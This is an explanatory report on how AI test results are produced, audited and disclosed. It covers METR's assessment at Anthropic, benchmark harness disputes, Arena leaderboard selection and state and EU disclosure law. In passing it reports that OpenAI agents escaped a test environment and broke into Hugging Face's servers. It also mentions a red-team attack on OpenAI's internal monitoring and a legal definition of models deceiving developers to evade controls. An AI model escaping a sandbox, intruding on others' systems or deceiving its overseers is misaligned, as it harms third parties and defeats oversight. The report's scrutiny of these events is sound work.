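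AISI turned off Astra's cyber filters to see what the model would attempt without them. It did the same for a test published on December 1, 2026, in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, where models had to break into a simulated company network with no planted weakness. Both Astra models succeeded. An ordinary customer couldn't have run this test properly, because the filters would probably have interfered. The results also don't show how often an attack would get through in the product on sale, which has the filters on.

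### The case for audits

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, argues that transparency alone isn't enough for people to judge how far to trust the most advanced AI companies. Some of the evidence is legitimately confidential, such as details that would help attackers or competitors, and much of it takes an expert to interpret. Readers also have reason to doubt companies that check their own work, given the record of self-checking in other industries. Published test results rarely show whether a company softened or withheld a bad one.

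Under the paper's proposal, outside experts would see the confidential evidence and publish their conclusions, much as financial auditors do. They would check a company's claims and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and the industry's best practice. They would look at the whole company, including security, staff decisions and models it uses only internally, because a model can do harm before anyone outside has access to it.

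This argument is convincing about the limits of publication, but it still requires readers to trust the auditor. Readers who can't assess the company's evidence can't assess the auditor's either. They have to judge whether the auditor would have spoken up if the company had been unsafe, and the best evidence for that is a record of having done so. METR has started to build such a record. In May, it wrote that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk (METR, 2026).

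Audits also differ in how much they can rule out, so *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At AAL-1, the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions mainly cover a particular system. At AAL-2, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and examine more of the company's risks. At AAL-4, they could rule out any deception serious enough to change their conclusions. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 soon for the leading ones. It describes AAL-3 and AAL-4 as not yet feasible.

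The levels would help readers because "audited" can otherwise mean almost anything. A clean result at AAL-1 holds only if the company told the auditors the truth about what they couldn't check. A company that advertises an audit should therefore state the audit's level alongside the claim.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 had some features of an AAL-2 audit, but it only addressed how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. If models help build better models, capabilities may improve faster than people can test them.

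METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees working at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August 12, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data.

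In mid-October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". A Japanese article, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), adds that the team's six members received company hardware and a place to work, and that Anthropic could not veto the publication of their risk analysis.

METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on November 5, 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

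The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. It suggested that the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

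METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If the pace of progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, then without AI's help Anthropic would have improved its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR considers the 80% figure very uncertain and thinks other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025.

Internal access changed what METR could show. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with the first Mythos model, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Anthropic's unreleased models make that argument much harder to believe. Mowshowitz also notes that METR's team had not expected a large acceleration, so the finding doesn't seem to simply reflect what they were looking for. One researcher, Ryan Greenblatt,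 had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times.

The redactions are the main weakness of the published report. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions freely, disclose that Anthropic had redacted the report, and list the important kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss.

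Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. That may be true, but METR also warns that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to combine them. Readers can examine the reasoning behind the 1.9 themselves, but they have to trust METR on much of the rest.

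The redactions would matter less if someone with legal authority could read the full version. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests giving unredacted reports to boards and, in some cases, regulators. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's call for Congress to subpoena Anthropic.

### What Anthropic's August report left out

METR also compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with the private one. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic publicly reported a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while its central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

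METR used Anthropic's private figures to calculate the speed-up implied by one leading indicator, and got 1.97 times. The public description of the speed-up as "less than two" was therefore true by that measure, but a reader could have taken it to mean 1.3. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) still agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion that the models it had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But the review found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. That finding came nearly four months after July 15, a long delay for a threshold meant to give early warning.

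The August report is good evidence for the central argument of *Frontier AI Auditing*. Nobody could have found the problem by reading the public version, because the sentence wasn't false and the estimate behind it was private. Anthropic deserves some credit for showing METR both versions and letting it publish the criticism.

### Cost, capture, scarce auditors and false comfort

METR's assessment took about 27 person-weeks for one question at one company. A company that spends billions on training could easily afford that, but a small developer might not be able to. Delay may be a bigger problem. OpenAI published four system cards in about the time METR needed for this assessment, so an audit of that depth for every model would either slow releases or arrive after them. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes periodic deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance, with automated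 monitoring for things that change quickly and extra reviews after major releases or incidents. Audit conclusions would expire once their assumptions no longer held.

Giving auditors access also creates a security risk, because every auditor that holds a company's secrets is another target for attackers. METR reported in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier in the year and had later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

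Capture happens when an auditor starts to serve the company it is supposed to check. If companies can choose and pay their auditors, they have a reason to choose lenient ones. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors disclose financial ties, work on standard terms and wait before moving between audit firms and AI companies. It also proposes an oversight body modelled on the one for auditors of American listed companies. These measures would help with conflicts of interest over money and jobs, but would do less about the dependence on access that METR described, unless companies had to provide it. The paper's many contributors include people from METR, Apollo and other organisations that would probably get more work if companies took its advice, which is a reason to look closely at its claims about how much auditing is necessary.

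Good auditors are scarce because they need to understand how tests of advanced models go wrong, and AI companies want to hire the same people. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with others. A small group of auditors could become too close to the few companies they check, while rapid growth could bring in firms that mostly fill in checklists.

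The most serious objection to outside evaluation for now is that it could give false comfort. A financial auditor checks accounts against established rules, but AI safety has few comparable rules. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might undermine human control. Companies report alignment scores, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to do well on those tests. An auditor could confirm that a company ran its tests honestly even if the tests measured the wrong thing.

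Cotra, who works at METR but wrote the essay in a personal capacity, wants more of the evidence made public so that people can develop standards without relying on opaque judgement. This partly conflicts with the confidentiality that makes audits necessary, but a company could publish its methods and the reasoning behind its conclusions even if it had to withhold training details. Until there are better standards, an audit is more useful for checking whether a company's statements match its private evidence, as METR did with "not yet by a factor of 2", than for certifying that a model is safe.

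### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Evaluators inside a company also depend on staff who are willing to talk to them. That became an issue at OpenAI in autumn 2026, when it fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Wall Street Journal first reported the firings, and by October 2, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) was citing reports that some material might have gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

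OpenAI said on October 9 that the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It didn't specify what information was involved.

The researchers dispute this. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the July incident in which its agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. He said that talking to METR was part of his job and that OpenAI gave no further details. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove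 sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the three shared and what the rules allowed. Both sides could be partly right, since someone can be authorised to talk to an evaluator and still pass on something the authorisation didn't cover. Later, on October 22, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, attacked OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new weaknesses. This counts against the idea that OpenAI was simply trying to shut METR out, though the exercise may have taken place before the firings.

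The letter also warned that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety. If that is true, evaluators at OpenAI could learn less than before, even with the same formal access. METR's work at Anthropic relied partly on about fifteen interviews, and employees who fear for their jobs are likely to give more guarded answers. A company could reduce that fear by publishing rules on what staff may share with evaluators and letting someone outside the employee's chain of command decide unclear cases. If it fired someone for breaking those rules, outsiders could at least check the accusation against them.

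### Protecting people who test without an invitation

Most outside researchers have no agreement with the company. They buy ordinary access and try to make the model fail, which can look like misuse. The company may suspend their accounts or threaten to sue, so researchers who need those accounts for their work may avoid the tests most likely to embarrass the company.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that companies promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for testing in good faith, provided the researchers follow rules for reporting flaws. Both promises are necessary because a researcher who is safe from a lawsuit still can't test without an account. The paper also suggests that trusted bodies such as universities could vet researchers in advance, since companies can't easily distinguish them from attackers.

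*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that policymakers and developers create targeted safe harbours for researchers and auditors. The protection would apply only to those who follow established best practice, and it would be designed to avoid a "liability gap", in which nobody has to answer for harm done during a test. The conditions matter because someone who wants instructions for a weapon could claim to be doing research. Reasonable conditions might require testers to stay out of other people's data, stop once they have shown that a flaw exists, and tell the company before they publish.

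The company shouldn't be the only judge of whether a researcher acted in good faith, because it has an interest in the answer. If it could withdraw protection whenever a finding embarrassed it, researchers would be little safer than before. A university or another outside body could hear disputes. The company could still block an account immediately if it saw a real danger, as long as the researcher could appeal. Protected researchers could publish freely about how the product fails, but they could test it only as sold. The public would still depend on auditors and governments to examine unreleased models and internal records.

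## How far company-reported results differ from independent ones

OpenAI reports a hallucination rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra, while Artificial Analysis measured 51%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The two tests probably count different things and divide by different totals, so both figures may be right. Readers need to know why such results differ, but testers rarely publish enough detail to explain it.

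### The Evaluation Cards audit

For *Evaluation Cards* (2026), Reuel, Chim and colleagues brought together about 102,000 published test results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks.

Of the 49,865 combinations of a model and a benchmark in the June 2026 data, 98.2% had results from only one party. That party was usually an outsider, so the main problem is the lack of a second result rather than companies testing their own models. Developer-only results were most common for benchmarks of agents, which carry out long tasks with tools (15.1%), and rare for safety benchmarks (0.8%). The safety figure may be too low, because the database contains only results that people contributed or that software could collect, and so may miss many of the private tests in companies' system cards.

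Reuel and colleagues compared the highest and lowest scores that different organisations had reported for the same model on the same test. They counted scores as divergent if the gap was more than 5% of the scoring scale, or five points on a scale from 0 to 100. They compared 181 groups of scores, and 94 (51.9%) diverged. GPT-5's scores on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, ranged from 84.7% to 98.9% across three organisations.

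The 181 groups behind the 51.9% figure are about 0.4% of the entries in the database and weren't chosen at random, so the figure doesn't show that half of all published scores are unreliable. Of the model-benchmark pairs with several reporters, only 7.2% diverged, apparently because many of those pairs had no scores on a common measure.

A fixed threshold also treats every measure alike, so hallucination rates of 1% and 4% would count as agreement even though one is four times the other. The method also doesn't account for chance. If two testers each gave a different set of 100 questions to a model that is right 80% of the time, their scores would be more than five points apart about a third of the time.

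Some of the disagreements may not be real. Reuel and colleagues checked a sample by hand and found that their software had matched benchmark names correctly only 77.4% of the time. One disagreement they cite is over Llama 3.2, which scored 20.9% on the benchmark MMLU-Pro according to Hugging Face and 61.8% according to Arcadia Impact. Llama 3.2 is a family of models of very different sizes, so the two organisations may have tested different ones. Neither organisation developed Llama, so both scores are independent results.

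Even a real difference between a company's score and an independent one doesn't show which is right. The independent tester may have set the model up badly, or the company may have given its model every advantage. Readers can rarely tell which happened, because the details they would need are nearly always missing. In the database, 96.5% of entries lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum response length or the temperature, which controls how random the model's replies are. For 180 pairs with results from both the developer and an outsider, the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of these settings on average and the developers' contained none. Some developers may have published the settings somewhere the database didn't capture, but readers would have to find them.

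### Two correct scores for Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. The player must work out the rules and the goal, and the score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, published results from two harnesses in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
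|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next. When the conversation gets long, it uses compaction, which condenses the earlier part instead of cutting it off.

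OpenAI had explained in July why these two features matter so much, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest moves too. With both features on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an interest in a harness that raised its scores, but ARC Prize later found a large effect in its own tests of Astra.

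Astra's results of 62.7% and 99.9% are both correct. It got 62.7% with the same simple interface as the other models, so that figure can be used to compare them. It got 99.9% with memory features that OpenAI designed for it, which any developer can use. The 99.9% figure is more relevant to a business that builds on those features. A business that connects the model to its own basic software may get results closer to 62.7%.

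The more serious mistake was to compare scores from different harnesses. Many reports, including one by The Next Web, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. That makes Astra's score look almost 13 times as high. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, about eight times Sol's score. That is still a large improvement, but Sol would probably have scored much higher with the other harness too.

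The software around a model, called a harness, can also remove the difference between competing models. The Next Web reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 but cleared every level with a harness that Nvidia built. A buyer who saw only the standard results would think Astra was about twice as good as Opus 5 at the benchmark's games, but the choice of harness may matter more than the choice of model.

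The score in OpenAI's launch post rose between the draft and the live version. Judging from the table, OpenAI probably replaced the maximum-effort result, 98.6%, with the best result at any of the six effort levels. Choosing the best level added little because all of the Provider Adapter scores were above 96%, but it could have added far more with the standard harness.

OpenAI wrote in the opening of its launch post that Astra "saaturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score" but didn't name the harness there. ARC Prize now reports both results on its leaderboard and labels them.

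### Llama 4 and the Chatbot Arena leaderboard

Independent rankings can mislead too, especially when companies know how to do well on them. On Chatbot Arena, people type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into a score for each model. When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of the model Maverick in *The Llama 4 herd* (2025).

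The experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on LMArena's site, where people vote on models. The downloadable standard version later ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The fall in rank exaggerates the difference in quality, since many models had similar scores, but a developer who chose Maverick for its ranking would have got a different model from the one people had voted for. LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the experimental version to appeal to human voters. That version wrote longer, more heavily formatted answers with many emoticons, and it dropped from second to fifth when the site adjusted for style.

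Meta denied training its models on test questions and blamed the uneven performance on early problems with how other services ran the models. That explanation was plausible for some results, but it doesn't account for Meta advertising a score from a version it hadn't released. According to The Decoder, Yann LeCun, who was then leaving as Meta's chief AI scientist, later said that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

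Artificial Analysis, an outside tester, also had to correct its figures for Llama 4 because it had not been accepting multiple-choice answers in the form "The best answer is A". After changing this rule, it raised the smaller model, Scout, from 36 to 43 on its index, but Maverick only from 49 to 50. Part of the gap between Meta's claims for Scout and the first independent score therefore came from the tester's grading.

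*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data from two million Chatbot Arena votes and found that a few companies could test many unreleased versions of a model there and publish only the score they preferred. Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard shortly before the Llama 4 launch. This is the same problem as running 20 tests and publishing only the five passes, except that the results come from an independent body and so look more trustworthy.

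The researchers entered two identical copies of one model to see how much chance alone could help. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The site, now called Arena, replied that the margins of error overlap and that the difference is ordinary noise. That is true, but a company can benefit from noise if it can choose the higher-scoring copy. With a margin of error of about 20 points, the highest-scoring of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average.

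How much companies gain in practice is less certain. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions in one part of their paper, and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. Arena objects that such figures depend on how much variation the researchers assumed between versions. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and says even this disappears as new people vote. Arena is probably right that new votes remove a gain due to luck, because they are as likely to be unlucky as lucky, but they don't remove an advantage that comes from a style voters like.

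Training on data from the site can also help. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of such data in one model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related benchmark rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena points out that this benchmark has only 500 questions and uses a model as the judge, so the result may not carry over to the real leaderboard.

Many of these researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on the site, and they disclosed this. Arena promised that if a developer tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes after release. Singh and colleagues wanted the site to publish every score, including those of private versions, which would be more useful because readers could see how many versions a company had tried. Willison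 similarly criticized Arena's first reply for leaving out the question of cherry-picking.

### Legal research tools that promised to avoid hallucinations

Companies that sell AI tools to lawyers have made especially bold claims about hallucinations. Their tools use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a legal database and gives the documents it finds to a language model, which writes the answer. In February 2024, a Thomson Reuters executive said that this method reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero" in its Westlaw AI research tool. Some in the industry advertised "hallucination-free" citations.

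In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested these claims. They wrote more than 200 legal questions and registered them before the test began, which made it harder to drop awkward ones later. They put the questions to Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, two Thomson Reuters tools and GPT-4, and checked the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement.

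Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of the questions and Westlaw's tool on 33%. GPT-4, which had no legal database, hallucinated on 43%, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). Retrieval seems to help. With about 200 questions, the margins of error are only five to seven points, so chance can't explain the difference between "nearly zero" and 33%.

Differing definitions explain part of the gap. Stanford HAI points out that a citation can be "hallucination-free" in the narrow sense that the cited case exists, even if the case doesn't support the claim. A vendor using this definition could truthfully advertise a tool as hallucination-free even if it often misdescribed the law. But the narrow definition doesn't excuse every error the researchers found. In one answer, Westlaw's tool cited a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that does not exist.

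The third tool, Ask Practical Law AI, hallucinated about half as often as Westlaw's tool, but more than 60% of its answers were incomplete, meaning it refused, missed the point or gave no sources. More than 40% of its complete answers contained a hallucination, compared with about 21% for Lexis+ AI.

Thomson Reuters replied in 2024 that its own tests had found Westlaw's tool to be about 90% accurate, and that the researchers had asked kinds of questions its customers rarely ask. The company may well be right about the questions, since Magesh and colleagues designed them partly to find weaknesses. A lawyer with routine questions could see fewer errors than the study found. But the 90% figure is of little use without the questions and grading rules behind it.

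The researchers tested these tools in May 2024, so the results are now old. In July 2025, the testing company Vals AI tested newer legal tools, which were 78% to 81% accurate. ChatGPT with web search scored 80%, and human lawyers scored 69%. Vals AI tested different products with different questions, so its results don't show whether Lexis+ AI or Westlaw's tool has improved. They suggest that a specialised legal tool isn't always more accurate than a general chatbot that can search the web.

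### Set-ups, chance, selection and misstatement

Most gaps between published results have one or more of four causes, and each calls for different evidence.

| Cause | Example | Evidence that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Different set-ups | Astra's 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 | The score moves when a tester changes one setting and nothing else |
| Chance | Identical models that scored 1052 and 1069 | Repeated tests differ in both directions, and the gap shrinks with more questions or votes |
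| Selection | A company publishes the best of many private versions | The score falls in a new test with the same settings, or a log shows unpublished runs |
| Misstatement | A company credits a product with another model's score | Records or staff contradict what the company published |

"Set-up" here includes the software, the questions, the grading and the definition of an error, so most of the dispute over legal tools is about set-up.

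The direction of the gaps is a first clue to whether they are due to chance. If they are, the company's score should be higher than the independent one about half the time. If the two scores differ on 20 tests, chance alone would make the company's score higher on 15 or more of them only about 2% of the time. A favourable set-up and selective publication both raise a company's scores, so such a pattern doesn't show which is responsible.

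A new test can help explain why a company's score differs from an independent one. If an outsider copies the company's set-up and gets the same score on new questions, the set-up probably explains the difference. If the score drops, the company may have published a lucky run or tuned the model to the old questions. Outsiders can run this test only if the company publishes its settings, which is why the missing details in the Evaluation Cards audit matter.

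Selective reporting of results is hard to detect without a list of every run. Reuel and her colleague Mike Hardy told Forlini that companies can quickly rerun evaluations under different conditions, a practice known as "benchmaxxing". After the launch of Astra, OpenAI raised one of its coding scores from 57.7% to 57.9%. The difference is too small to matter to a buyer, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how many runs there were or whether the company would have replaced 57.7% with a lower score, such as 57.5%.

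Misstatement is the most serious cause and the hardest for outsiders to prove, because a false figure can look just like one from an unusual set-up. The best evidence usually comes from inside the company, as with LeCun's remark and METR's comparison of the public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report. Even then, the published words may be true. Meta wrote that an "experimental chat version" had earned the score, but few readers would have realised that they couldn't download that version.

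Without evidence of that kind, a reader who finds a large gap between company and independent results should suspect the test set-up before dishonesty. Astra's score moved by 37 points when ARC Prize changed only the harness and the effort level.

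## What the law requires companies to disclose and to substantiate

A company that advertises a false accuracy figure can break consumer protection law, even if no law required it to publish one. Newer laws on advanced AI also require companies to publish some test results and give others to a regulator. These requirements mostly concern catastrophes, such as an AI-assisted biological attack, and rarely cover the errors an ordinary user is likely to encounter.

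### What California's SB 53 makes companies publish

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the full text. The act covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

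Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. The report must include the release date, the model's intended uses and a way to contact the company, but it need not include test results. Large frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. They can put all of this in a system card.

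SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading control.

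The requirements on testing are loose. A summary doesn't have to include the number of test items, the harness or the grader. A large developer must describe its approach to using outside evaluators, but the act doesn't require it to use any, so it could comply by reporting that none took part. It is also unclear whether the "extent" of evaluators' involvement includes the number of days they had or their freedom to publish without permission.

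Large developers must also publish a framework that explains how they set risk thresholds and what they do when a model reaches one. The state can seek a penalty if they don't follow it, which gives legal force to policies that used to be voluntary. But if a framework says only that the company "may consider" pausing development, the company could probably continue development without violating it.

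Companies may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Deciding what counts as misleading may be hard. For example, if the state challenged Anthropic's statement that AI had sped up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2", the company could argue that this was a reasonable description of an uncertain number.

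The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million a year. Only the state's attorney general can sue. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer that published nothing would break the law but face no fine under the act.

The computing threshold may also miss important models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that the company used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. If the state counts operations the same way, Anthropic could have released those models without a transparency report. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, whether to update the definition.

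### What companies tell California in confidence

Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The public can't get these documents through a records request. From 2027, the office must give the legislature and the governor an annual report of anonymised, combined information about incidents.

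The act defines an incident narrowly. The definition includes harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true and some events that cause death or injury. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside dedicated tests and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents don't appear to have injured anyone or done a billion dollars in damage when they broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026. OpenAI may not have had to report the break-in to California unless the agents also deceived it in the way the act describes.

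SB 53 protects staff who work on these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. The list doesn't include outside evaluators, so this part of the act would probably not have protected Tomek Korbak's communications with METR, whatever they contained.

GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the law as a way to gather evidence for future policy. Companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check the companies' claims. But the law provides for much more disclosure than checking. It requires no outside audit and gives the Office of Emergency Services no routine right to inspect a company's tests. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the bill's approach "very light-touch".

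*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that without compulsory outside verification, California may be able to enforce SB 53 only in fairly egregious cases. The group cites the report on which California based the law, in which experts concluded that "transparency alone is insufficient" because tobacco companies had distorted public understanding despite the available evidence.

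### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that it would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026, Hochul signed amendments that brought the act into line with SB 53.

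MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that California's wording replaced much of the act's original text, including the definition of which models it covers. Large developers will therefore have to provide much the same summaries of tests and outside evaluators in New York as in California, and can make similar redactions. They will have to report incidents within 72 hours, which is faster than California requires. New York's Department of Financial Services can make further rules, which could eventually force companies to be more specific about their tests.

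Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a December 2025 executive order in which President Trump told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, and SB 53 remains in force.

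### What the EU's AI Office sees

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required companies that release new general-purpose models to document how they tested them and what they found. Companies must give this record to the EU's AI Office or a national authority on request, and they must tell businesses that build on the model about its capabilities and limits. They have to publish a summary of their training data, but they don't have to publish their test results. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts this with California, where the reports are public.

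Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them with standardised methods, carry out and document adversarial testing, and report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

The *Code of Practice* for general-purpose models (2025) is voluntary, and companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, while Meta refused. Under the code's safety chapter, a company sends the AI Office a report on each model with its evaluation results, samples of test inputs and outputs, and any available reports from outside evaluators. The company must arrange an independent outside evaluation unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or the company has searched for a qualified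 evaluator and can't find one. If no outside evaluator took part, the company must justify that, whereas California only requires it to disclose that none did.

The code requires much less public disclosure. Signatories have to publish a summary of the report only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards.

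The EU can impose much larger fines than California. The Next Web reports that since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their sale, and fine their makers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a global turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

### Accuracy figures for high-risk systems

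The AI Act will eventually require accuracy figures for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring or medical devices. Under Article 15, these systems must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the developer must state that level and the metrics behind it in the instructions. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe the accuracy users can expect, any known or foreseeable circumstances that could change it, and the human oversight measures that Article 14 requires.

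Suppose a hiring tool sorts 94% of English applications correctly but only 81% of those in other languages. If the developer knew this, reporting only "94% accurate" would not be enough. Most launch posts would not meet this standard. But the EU AI Act sets neither a minimum accuracy nor a common metric, so two vendors could both comply while reporting figures that a buyer can't compare. Article 15 only tells the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

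The instructions go to the organisation that uses the system, such as an employer, not to the job applicants it rejects. As adopted in 2024, the Act also provides for a public database that will include the instructions for many high-risk systems, but not for those used in policing or migration.

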